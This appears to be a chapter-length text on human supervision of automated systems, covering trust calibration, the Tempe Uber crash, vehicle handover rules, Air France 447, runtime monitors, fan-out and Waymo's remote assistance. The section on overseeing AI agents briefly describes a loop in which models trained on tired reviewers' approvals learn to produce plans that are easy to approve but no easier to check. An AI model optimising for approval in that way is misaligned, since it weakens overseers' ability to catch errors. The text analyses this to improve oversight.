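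Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and can lead to *misuse*, in which people rely on the system when they should not. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities and can lead to *disuse*, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

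Lee and See also distinguish *resolution* from *specificity*. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. A remote assistant with specific trust might rely on a taxi to detect parked cars but check its judgement about fire hoses.

Calibration alone doesn't ensure that a person catches failures. The invented figures below illustrate how a more reliable system can make the person monitoring it less likely to catch a given failure.

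| System | Failures in 10,000 runs | Share the monitor catches | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| First upgrade | 40 | 40% | 24 |
| Second upgrade | 10 | 20% | 8 |

The number of missed failures is the total number of failures multiplied by the share the monitor doesn't catch. The first upgrade cuts failures by 60%, but the monitor relaxes and the number missed rises from 20 to 24. A developer who assumed the monitor would still catch 80% would expect only 8. After the second upgrade, fewer failures are missed than at the start, even though the monitor is only a quarter as likely to catch any given failure.

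The monitor in this example may be perfectly calibrated. They can correctly believe that the first upgrade works 99.6% of the time and still not know which 40 runs to check. Knowing specifically where the system fails is more useful. A certifier should also ask what share of failures the monitor catches in the system as it will operate, not in an earlier version that failed more often.

### The death in Tempe

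On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

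| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detects the pedestrian but does not recognise her as one |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises an imminent collision and holds back hard braking for one second |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| About 0.2 seconds | The software sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually |
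| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had designed the car to delay hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. They had also designed it not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent a collision.

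The design therefore depended on an operator who was often not watching the road. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in about the last three minutes. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes.

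The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Loss of vigilance explains the operator's failure to do so better than loss of skill, since the NTSB ruled out fatigue, inexperience and lack of knowledge of the system. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and the NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, meaning reduced monitoring of a system that usually works.

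A single crash can't show how much of the distraction the automation caused, since people also use phones while driving ordinary cars. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether drivers look away from the road more when partial automation is on.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against complacency. Uber had tools for checking on its operators but did not use them properly. Fortune reported that Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

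Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results may be optimistic, but they support Bainbridge's advice for failures that develop within seconds. She recommended a reliable automatic response whatever the cost, and not building the process if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

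Nineteen minutes before the crash, the car warned the operator that its automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could still respond to an alert, but the alert about the pedestrian came too late to help. The time people need to take over depends on more than how quickly they first react.

### Does overseeing AI agents wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to software agents, summarising their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while checking a long, fast stream of plans, commands and results. They argue that delegating work to agents weakens, over time, the judgement users need to check it. Repeated requests for permission also cause approval fatigue.

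Mitchell and colleagues combine decades of research on older automation with newer evidence about language models and coding agents. Initial research found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A study of experienced developers found that they trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some users report that supervising coding agents is tedious and that their attention drifts.

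The findings make the claim plausible but do not establish it. Writing an essay with AI differs from overseeing an agent, and brain connectivity does not measure how many errors someone catches. The developers may have taken shortcuts because they lacked time, not because they had lost ability. A better test would have two groups of programmers look for planted errors in the same code, before and after six months in which one group supervised agents and the other wrote code by hand. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how these abilities change in practice.

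The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves a plan because it sounds confident. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success and trains on it, later versions may produce plans that are easier to approve but no easier to check. This is an inference about what could happen that depends on how developers use approvals. The loop would be weaker if they checked approvals against independent evidence of whether the work was correct, as the paper recommends.

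One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents take actions a person has to authorise, whereas search engines return results for a person to evaluate, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. These are reasons to expect slow adaptation, but they don't show that people fail to adapt. In the 2025 ship-collision experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, brief instructions improved how people used an imperfect aid. This gives some support to the view that people will adapt, though the result concerns when to follow advice, not whether people keep the skill to work without it.

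Mitchell and colleagues say better tools can help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that people rarely examine them in detail. They therefore want employers to change schedules, training and incentives as well.

### Countermeasures

Bainbridge and, more than 40 years later, Mitchell and colleagues recommend some of the same remedies, including practice. Bainbridge suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, use a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react fast requires a realistic one. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so training should also cover general strategies for diagnosing problems. Mitchell and colleagues want users to do their task regularly without AI. For the programmer, that might mean moving a small database by hand every month. Neither paper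 establishes how much practice is enough.

The targeting study and the 2014 finding about decisions provide some experimental support for active tasks. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. But the task has to require thought. Bainbridge notes that operators can write readings in a log without noticing what the readings are. She also cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

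An employer can also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. If an agent makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 changes, it would take years to collect enough real mistakes to measure a reviewer's catch rate, but 20 planted errors give a quick estimate. If she catches 14, her catch rate is about 70%, with a plausible range of roughly 46% to 88%. The estimate only applies to errors like the planted ones, and someone has to remove any planted errors she misses before the work goes live.

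Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors carry some of that risk even though the agent has not become less reliable. Telling reviewers that errors will be planted, and showing them afterwards which ones were, should help them distinguish planted errors from the agent's own. Mitchell and colleagues propose responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. They also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

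Breaks and rotation address fatigue and loss of vigilance, and rotation into unassisted work also gives people practice. Mackworth's half-hour limit is a reason to keep watches short, but the right length probably depends on the task. In Tempe, the operator's longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came only about 15 minutes after she entered public roads, so a break every half hour would have come too late to prevent it.

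## Handing control between machine and person

A handover can go from machine to person or from person to machine. The operator in Tempe took the controls three seconds after her car warned her that its automation was disengaging. A designer has to allow time for a person to take the controls and to understand the road around them, and the three seconds cover only the first.

### The steps of a handover

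Suppose a car with SAE Level 3 automation approaches motorway roadworks while the driver reads on a phone. The handover has six steps, and each can fail separately.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the limit | The car recognises that it cannot drive through the roadworks | It notices too late or not at all |
| Alert | A sound, light or vibration reaches the driver | The driver is asleep, or mistakes the signal for a phone message |
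| Reorient | The driver looks up and works out what the car and the traffic are doing | The driver sees the cones but not the lorry alongside |
| Decide | The driver chooses to brake, change lane or let the car stop | The driver picks a lane change when braking would be safer |
| Act | The driver puts the phone down and steers or brakes | The driver steers too sharply |
| Confirm | Driver and car agree on who has control | The driver lets go, thinking the car is still steering |

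Problems are hardest to detect when the system's own information is wrong. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that a system should check while it runs that it is still within the limits of its certification. If a sensor should report 20 times a second and the rate drops to 10, the software can easily detect the fault. A miscalibrated sensor that sends wrong values at the right rate is often harder to catch, so the driver may get no alert.

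When one pilot hands control to another, they confirm it aloud: one says "your airplane" and the other says "my airplane". In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, the computer scientist John Rushby contrasts this exchange with current cockpit automation, which can hand a pilot a difficult situation without warning.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a comparable procedure for cars with automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways and similar roads without further input from the driver. When the system requests a handover, the driver can take control by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is enough on its own only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze. When the system switches off, it must notify the driver, and the car may not automatically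 switch to another mode that keeps steering or controlling speed.

A driver may also ask for control while unfit to take it. On 1 October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road safety group proposed a change to UN Regulation 185, a newer and broader set of rules for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the change would let certain systems begin switching off at a user's request only if they can assess that the user is available to drive.

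### Planned and forced handovers

A planned handover happens at a point the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, so the car can give the driver plenty of notice. Regulation 157 requires the car to request the handover early enough that it could come to a standstill before the exit if the driver doesn't respond.

Roadworks, bad weather, a load falling from a lorry or a system fault may give much less notice, so the car must alert the driver as soon as it detects them. A fault can also damage what the car needs to keep driving until the driver takes over. A car that loses a forward sensor, for example, has to alert the driver, hold its lane and possibly stop, with a poorer view of the road.

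### How long drivers take

Most of the evidence on takeover times comes from driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest synthesis in this literature, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, and only five of those studies used a real car. The studies measured takeover time from the alert, or from the event that called for action, to the driver's first intervention. Many counted turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10% as an intervention.

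The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation describes variation between conditions, not between drivers, so it is no basis for estimating how many drivers would need more than, say, 6 seconds.

Comparisons within the same experiment show what changes the average.

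| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a hands-free visual task, such as watching a mounted screen | +0.29 s |
| Having more time available | +1.35 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Getting a sound instead of only a visual alert | −1.41 s |

Each of the last two rows is based on five or fewer studies. The large gap between handheld and hands-free tasks suggests that much of the delay is physical. In another experiment by Zhang's group, drivers needed more time to move their arms from the task to the controls than to notice and process the alert. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent. Regulation 157 only partly achieves this. It requires the car to blank films and other entertainment on its built-in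 displays when it requests a handover, but the car cannot stop the driver from holding a phone.

Simulator results could underestimate or overestimate how long real drivers take to respond. Most of the experiments tested the same people more than once, and people respond faster the second time, whereas a real driver might get a first request to take over after months of uneventful trips. The average also leaves out anyone who never responded. On the other hand, participants know they cannot be hurt, so they may feel less need to hurry.

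### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Drivers take longer to take over control when they are given more time. In one experiment, participants given a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average, while in another, people told to brake for a bright red stop sign did so in 0.87 seconds. Neither number measures how fast a driver can understand traffic, because drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over, while drivers in an emergency may steer or brake first and work out the situation afterwards.

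A short takeover time can be a bad sign. Several studies that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers reacted quickly but dangerously, braking hard or steering sharply, when they had little time or were under high mental workload. Alerts that indicate where the danger is did not make drivers take over faster on average, but they may still help drivers choose a better response. A developer who compared alerts only by takeover time could discard the more useful one.

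*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) reviews takeover time together with the time available and the quality of the takeover. It credits the 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies with showing that more time improves performance, but the meta-analysis measured only takeover speed. For better quality, the meta-analysis relies on earlier reviews, including one of 11 studies, so the claim is plausible but has less evidence behind it than the figure of 129 suggests.

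A driver who grips the wheel after 2 seconds but cannot say whether the next lane is clear has completed only the physical part of the handover. To test whether drivers also understand the traffic around them, an experimenter could pause the simulator a few seconds after the alert, blank the screen and ask where the nearby vehicles are and which of them is braking. The experimenter could also record how close each driver comes to a collision after taking over.

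### Why the slow tail matters more than the mean

Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, including those who never respond, so the average takeover time is a weak guide to crash risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If half of drivers respond within 2.5 seconds and the spread is typical (a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale), the mean is 2.8 seconds, but about 28 drivers in 10,000 need more than 10 seconds.

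If the drivers are holding phones and every response takes 50% longer, the mean rises by only 1.4 seconds, about as much as in the experiments with handheld devices. But the number who need more than 10 seconds rises ninefold, to about 250 in 10,000. A developer who looked only at the means would underestimate how much more often the car has to operate without its driver.

Average response times give some information about the slowest responses. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation, so conditions with slower averages also tended to have more varied response times. But they warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and that their results cannot show how much time is safe to allow. A developer who has to set that time needs data on every individual response in its own trials, with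 any lack of response counted as a failure.

### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

Regulation 157 allows a car to drive itself at up to 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second. After an ordinary request for a handover, the car must keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, the regulation's term for stopping as safely as circumstances allow. The figures in the table are for a car that holds a constant speed until the manoeuvre begins and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the limit it should normally aim to stay within.

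| Time after the request | Distance covered | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 98 metres | Average first intervention in the simulator studies |
| 4 seconds | 144 metres | Latest moment for the car to escalate its warning |
| 10 seconds | 361 metres | Earliest normal start of the minimum risk manoeuvre |
| 19 seconds | 524 metres | Standstill |

Ten seconds is well above the average in the experiments. An earlier review of 17 studies also considered 10 seconds adequate, and another judged that a fully distracted driver could not take over successfully with less than 7 seconds. But the drivers who waited almost 20 seconds during the 60-second countdown show that many people would use more time if they had it.

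The United Nations requires the car to keep driving during those 10 seconds, to brake for a stationary vehicle ahead and to make an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent, so avoiding a crash does not depend on the driver. Uber's test car in Tempe, by contrast, held back hard braking partly so that the operator could take over.

The car must also check that the driver is available before it needs help. At least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, must each have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise the car warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must request a handover. These limits are tolerable only because the car can keep driving in the meantime. A driver who fell asleep just after passing the check could sleep for 45 seconds before the request, while the car covered about 1.6 kilometres.

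The exception is a severe failure, such as one in the brakes or the main computer. The car may then begin to stop at once and may be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements. It only has to *aim* to enable a safe handover, so the driver is guaranteed the least time and help when the car is in the worst condition.

The amendments have so far left the 10-second rule unchanged. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four supplements put forward by the end of 2025, on matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference, and none of the summaries mentions handover timing. The rule may become less important, though. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. A proposal on the agenda for the same month, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN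 R157* (2026), would exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new rules.

### Air France 447 and automation that gives up

In 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. At cruising altitude, only a narrow range of speeds is fast enough to keep the wings from stalling and slow enough to keep the aircraft from shaking. The crew had to stay inside that range without knowing their speed.

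Autopilots disconnect by design when their sensor readings conflict too much. The NASA-funded report *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt, Rushby and colleagues, 2018) explains that safety assessments of today's aircraft implicitly treat this as safe because the pilots will take over. That assumption is weakest when, as here, the fault that disconnects the autopilot also deprives the pilots of information, so they have to diagnose the problem while flying the aircraft by hand.

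The assumption is even weaker with one pilot, who may be fighting a cockpit fire when the automation disconnects. Rushby argues that automation in such an aircraft should "never give up". At the least, it should hand over control in a structured way, as two pilots do. But the automation can wait for someone to accept control only if it can keep flying in the meantime, so it still has to cope with the problem for some time. Cars under Regulation 157 already do this on a small scale. If the driver doesn't take over, they keep control for 10 seconds and then until they stop.

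Coping with the loss of airspeed readings on Air France 447 need not have required great intelligence. Pilots who lose these readings are supposed to hold the aircraft's pitch and engine thrust constant. Alves and colleagues suggest that automation could offer to do this while the pilot looked for the fault, and might do slightly better by using the last good air data together with the aircraft's speed over the ground. The crew's problem therefore seems to have been solvable, since a procedure existed, but they had to recognise which procedure applied while already flying by hand.

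Alves and colleagues also cite United flight 232, which lost all its hydraulics in 1989. The pilots steered by varying engine thrust. An adaptive controller might do the same, but the case is also a reason to keep people involved, because the crew found a way to control the aircraft after its normal controls failed. Automation that keeps the aircraft flying is most useful if it leaves the crew free to think and lets them take control when they have a better idea.

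### Why certifiers have no place for it

An aircraft without airspeed data is outside the conditions its certification covers, and nobody can show that flying it is safe, whether the pilot or the automation is in control. Rushby therefore says that automation that continues to handle such a situation falls outside standard certification concepts.

Alves and colleagues propose lower requirements for such emergencies. The system would abandon its original destination and try to land as soon as possible, and air traffic control would treat the aircraft as if a human pilot had declared an emergency. They warn that a manufacturer might label difficult but foreseeable situations as emergencies to avoid producing the evidence those situations require. They also warn that the emergency mode might switch on when nothing is wrong, replacing a fully certified system with a less certain one.

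They call the lower requirements uncontroversial, which seems optimistic, because a certifier would still need a standard. One possible standard is that the emergency mode must do better than the abrupt handover that would happen without it, even if it could not meet the usual standard for normal flight. To test this, an applicant could block the airspeed readings in a simulator, hand the aircraft to some crews without warning, and let the automation hold pitch and thrust for others. The logic that switches the emergency mode on might still have to meet the usual standard, since it runs on every flight.

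### When stopping is unsafe

If nobody takes over, the best fallback depends on where the system is. A car can usually stop, but stopping in a fast motorway lane obstructs the traffic behind it. Regulation 157 therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. If traffic or a fault prevents this, the car may still stop in its own lane with its hazard lights on.

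Stopping can also be safe for one car but harmful to a city, as when driverless taxis stopped on San Francisco streets during a power cut. An aircraft in flight can't pull over, so it has to hold steady, divert or land, all of which require working controls and some knowledge of its position. Engineers call a system *fail-stop* if it shuts down after a fault and *fail-operational* if it keeps working. A fail-operational system is more demanding because the backup has to work until the aircraft lands.

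### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a complex controller without proving that it always behaves safely. The complex controller normally runs the system. A much simpler monitor, which engineers can check thoroughly, compares the controller's behaviour with a set of safety rules. If the behaviour is about to break a rule, the monitor switches control to a simple backup.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a taxi travels at 50 km/h and its backup can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The taxi needs about 16 metres to stop, and covers another 4 metres if switching takes 0.3 seconds, so the monitor must act when an obstacle is still at least 20 metres ahead. If the monitor acts at 40 metres, it will often brake for things that the main controller would have steered around. Rushby warns that false alarms can be dangerous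 as well as annoying.

The case for keeping the monitor simple rests on the limits of testing. By Rushby's figures, all the aircraft of one type may fly about a billion hours in total, while testers can manage about 100,000. After 100,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 100,000 without one is only about 50%, and the chance of a billion is negligible. Engineers therefore need other grounds for believing that software has no dangerous faults, such as explicit requirements and a design they can inspect. A monitor with a short list of rules can have both, unlike a neural network.

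Rushby uses a theory he developed with Bev Littlewood to assess the monitor by the probability that it contains no faults. Suppose the main controller would do something unsafe once in 10,000 hours, and engineers put the chance that the monitor is faulty at 1%. Even if a faulty monitor never caught anything, the expected rate of uncaught unsafe actions would be 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million hours. This calculation assumes that the rules cover every unsafe action, that the backup always works and that the monitor receives correct information.

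The last assumption can fail for the monitor and the main controller at once. Alves and colleagues give the example of a rule that landing gear should be up when the aircraft is more than 5,000 feet above the ground or faster than 250 knots, except in emergencies. Even a perfectly programmed monitor cannot apply the speed part of that rule if ice has blocked the pitot tubes. Shared power supplies, maps and mistaken assumptions can also make both systems fail together.

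Rushby suggests the monitor might use the same sensors as the main controller but interpret their data independently. This would have addressed part of the problem in Tempe, where the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian. A monitor that only checked for obstacles in the car's path would not have needed to classify her. Rushby believes such monitors would "surely" have prevented that crash. Volvo's simulation of its own emergency braking gives this some support, but a monitor tuned to avoid false alarms might still have reacted late.

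A monitor that independently interpreted the same airspeed readings would have done little to help Air France 447, because the readings were wrong. It would have needed another source of information, such as satellite measurements of ground speed, though even these don't account for wind. To find weaknesses like this, an applicant can list everything the monitor, main controller and backup share, disable each item in a simulator and check whether the system still reaches a safe state.

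## One person supervising many systems

The driver of an SAE Level 3 car has only one vehicle to take over, while remote staff at a driverless taxi company may each support dozens, several of which can need help at once. How many systems a person can support depends on how often each one needs attention and for how long. It also depends on whether requests arrive together, which is harder to predict.

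### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

*Neglect time* is how long a person can ignore a system before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. *Fan-out* is the number of systems one person can serve. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University developed these measures for robots in the early 2000s.

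The basic formula follows from the cycle of a single robot. The robot works alone for the neglect time (NT), a person attends to it for the interaction time (IT), and the cycle repeats. The person is therefore busy for IT out of every NT + IT. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this fraction the robot's attention demand. If each robot takes up a ninth of a person's time, the person can serve nine of them, so fan-out is the fraction turned upside down:

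Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

For example, suppose a taxi drives alone for 160 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help from a person. Fan-out is 160/20 + 1, or 9. While the first taxi drives, the person has time to help eight others, and the "+ 1" is the first taxi.

A designer can raise fan-out by making the robot more independent or each interaction shorter, but a longer neglect time is not always an improvement. A slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so a person can ignore it for longer, but it also gets less done. Olsen and Goodrich also imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more effort than its independence saves.

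In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched mazes. Eight people, each with 18 robots and 10 targets to find, raced for cash prizes. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots making progress at any moment.

| Type of robot | Fan-out in a cluttered maze | Fan-out in a clearer maze |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
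| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around obstacles it can sense | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The controls were the same throughout, so the difference between controlling one or two robots and controlling nine came from the robot and the maze. A claim that one person can supervise a certain number of vehicles means little without a description of the vehicles and their surroundings. The display also matters. When Olsen and Wood used a lower-resolution screen that forced people to scroll, the estimated effort per interaction rose by 25% to 46%.

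They also found that neglect time is easy to overestimate. They first measured it by leaving a robot alone and timing how long it kept going. In practice, people stepped in sooner because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get around an obstacle. The researchers switched to *activity time*, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. A taxi company could make the same mistake if it measured only how long its cars can drive unaided and its staff were free to step in whenever they felt uneasy.

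Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling that robot's situation, solving the problem and entering the command. The first two steps probably take longer as the number of robots grows, so a person with 20 robots may need more time for each than a person with five.

### What waiting and lost awareness take off

The basic formula describes a perfect operator. Nehme and Cummings (2007) point out in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that it assumes vehicles never queue, and that the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs help and always attends to the right one.

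Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

WT covers the time a vehicle waits for help because the operator is helping another vehicle or has not realised that this one needs it. If the taxis in the earlier example also wait 20 seconds each time, fan-out falls from 9 to 5 (160/40 + 1).

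An experiment by Cummings and Mitchell suggests that people lose more time by failing to notice problems than by being busy. Twelve participants each supervised four simulated uncrewed aircraft on a bombing mission, in one quieter and one busier half-hour session. On average, aircraft waited 35 seconds in a queue while the participant was busy and 264 seconds because the participant hadn't noticed they needed attention. When the researchers put the waits from the busier session into the formula, predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much help the software gave.

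The 36% fall came with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Participants who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed their attention.

These percentages are rough because only three people used each version. The researchers also counted participants as unaware whenever an aircraft needed help and they were doing nothing, though they might have noticed the problem and still been thinking. Waiting time depends on the number of vehicles, so a wait measured with four aircraft does not directly apply to a fleet of 40.

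Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A company that plans for its staff to be busy every minute can therefore expect poor decisions, even if the formula gives the right number of people.

### Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, avoids part of the awareness problem by having each car request help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its remote staff do not continuously watch any car or group of cars. They respond to specific queries from the driving software with advice that it can use or reject. However, a car may get no help if its software does not detect that it is in difficulty.

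As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The 70 include an Event Response Team, based only in the United States, which deals with emergency crews and the aftermath of collisions. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only this team could move a stopped vehicle. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines.

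Waymo's figures support its claim that its agents are not secretly driving the cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the company gives more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if every agent were busy every second, that would be about 106 seconds of help per ride. The cars drive about 10 miles per ride, including any distance without passengers, which takes far longer. But the same figures are consistent with 5 seconds of help per ride or with 90, so they show little about how much the cars depend on people.

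### Remote driving and latency

Tesla allows its remote operators to drive its cars. In a letter of 26 March 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, the company wrote that operators may temporarily take direct control as a last resort, after other interventions have failed, TechSpot reported. They can drive at up to 10 mph. Remote driving leaves almost no neglect time, so fan-out is about 1 while an operator is driving. A company that rarely uses remote driving can still have many cars per operator on average, but a few cars stuck at once would occupy several people.

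Remote driving is also more sensitive to *latency*, the delay while data travels between the car and the remote person. Waymo gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. A remote driver sees the road after one delay, and the command to brake reaches the car after another. With 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 10 mph travels 2.2 metres in that time, not counting the driver's reaction time. Half a second matters much less to someone telling a stationary car whether a lane is closed, though the advice could still be out of date if a pedestrian has just stepped forward.

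Other companies gave Senator Edward J. Markey's office different figures or none, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | No figure in the report |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No figure in the report |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back | No figure in the report |
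| Zoox | No figure in the report | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

According to the report, research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established an equivalent limit for remote assistance. Tesla's missing latency figure is therefore the most important gap in the table, since Tesla is the company that told Markey its staff can drive the car. Worst-case latency is more informative than the average, just as the slowest drivers matter most in a handover. A connection that is usually fast can still fail when many people are using the network.

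### What the companies withheld

On 3 February 2026, Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent the seven companies 14 questions about their remote assistance. All seven declined to say how often people intervene. His report argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, and that the public needs the figure to judge the risks.

Markey was campaigning for regulation, and his report's language reflects that, but his office also published the companies' replies, so readers can check what they answered. Estimating fan-out requires the missing figure. Without it, an outsider cannot tell whether Waymo's 70 agents are mostly idle or close to their limit.

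The number of interventions alone would not show how much the cars depend on people. One company might record 100 quick confirmations that a traffic light is out, while another records five cases in which a person redrew a car's path around a crash. The second company's cars may depend on people more, despite the lower count. A useful disclosure would include the length and type of each request, how often the car rejected the answer, and how long cars waited during the busiest hour of the year.

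### The San Francisco power cut

The busiest hours for Waymo's agents may have come on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark and mobile phone networks failed in places. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

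Some of the cars stopped at dark junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle, so drivers had to swerve around them. According to Fortune, one resident said five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, describes what went wrong. The software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

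Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The company's account omits how many requests the cars made and how long they waited. The figure of 7,000 crossings is hard to interpret without those numbers, because it leaves out the junctions where a car got stuck.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems.

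### Why an average ratio hides the problem

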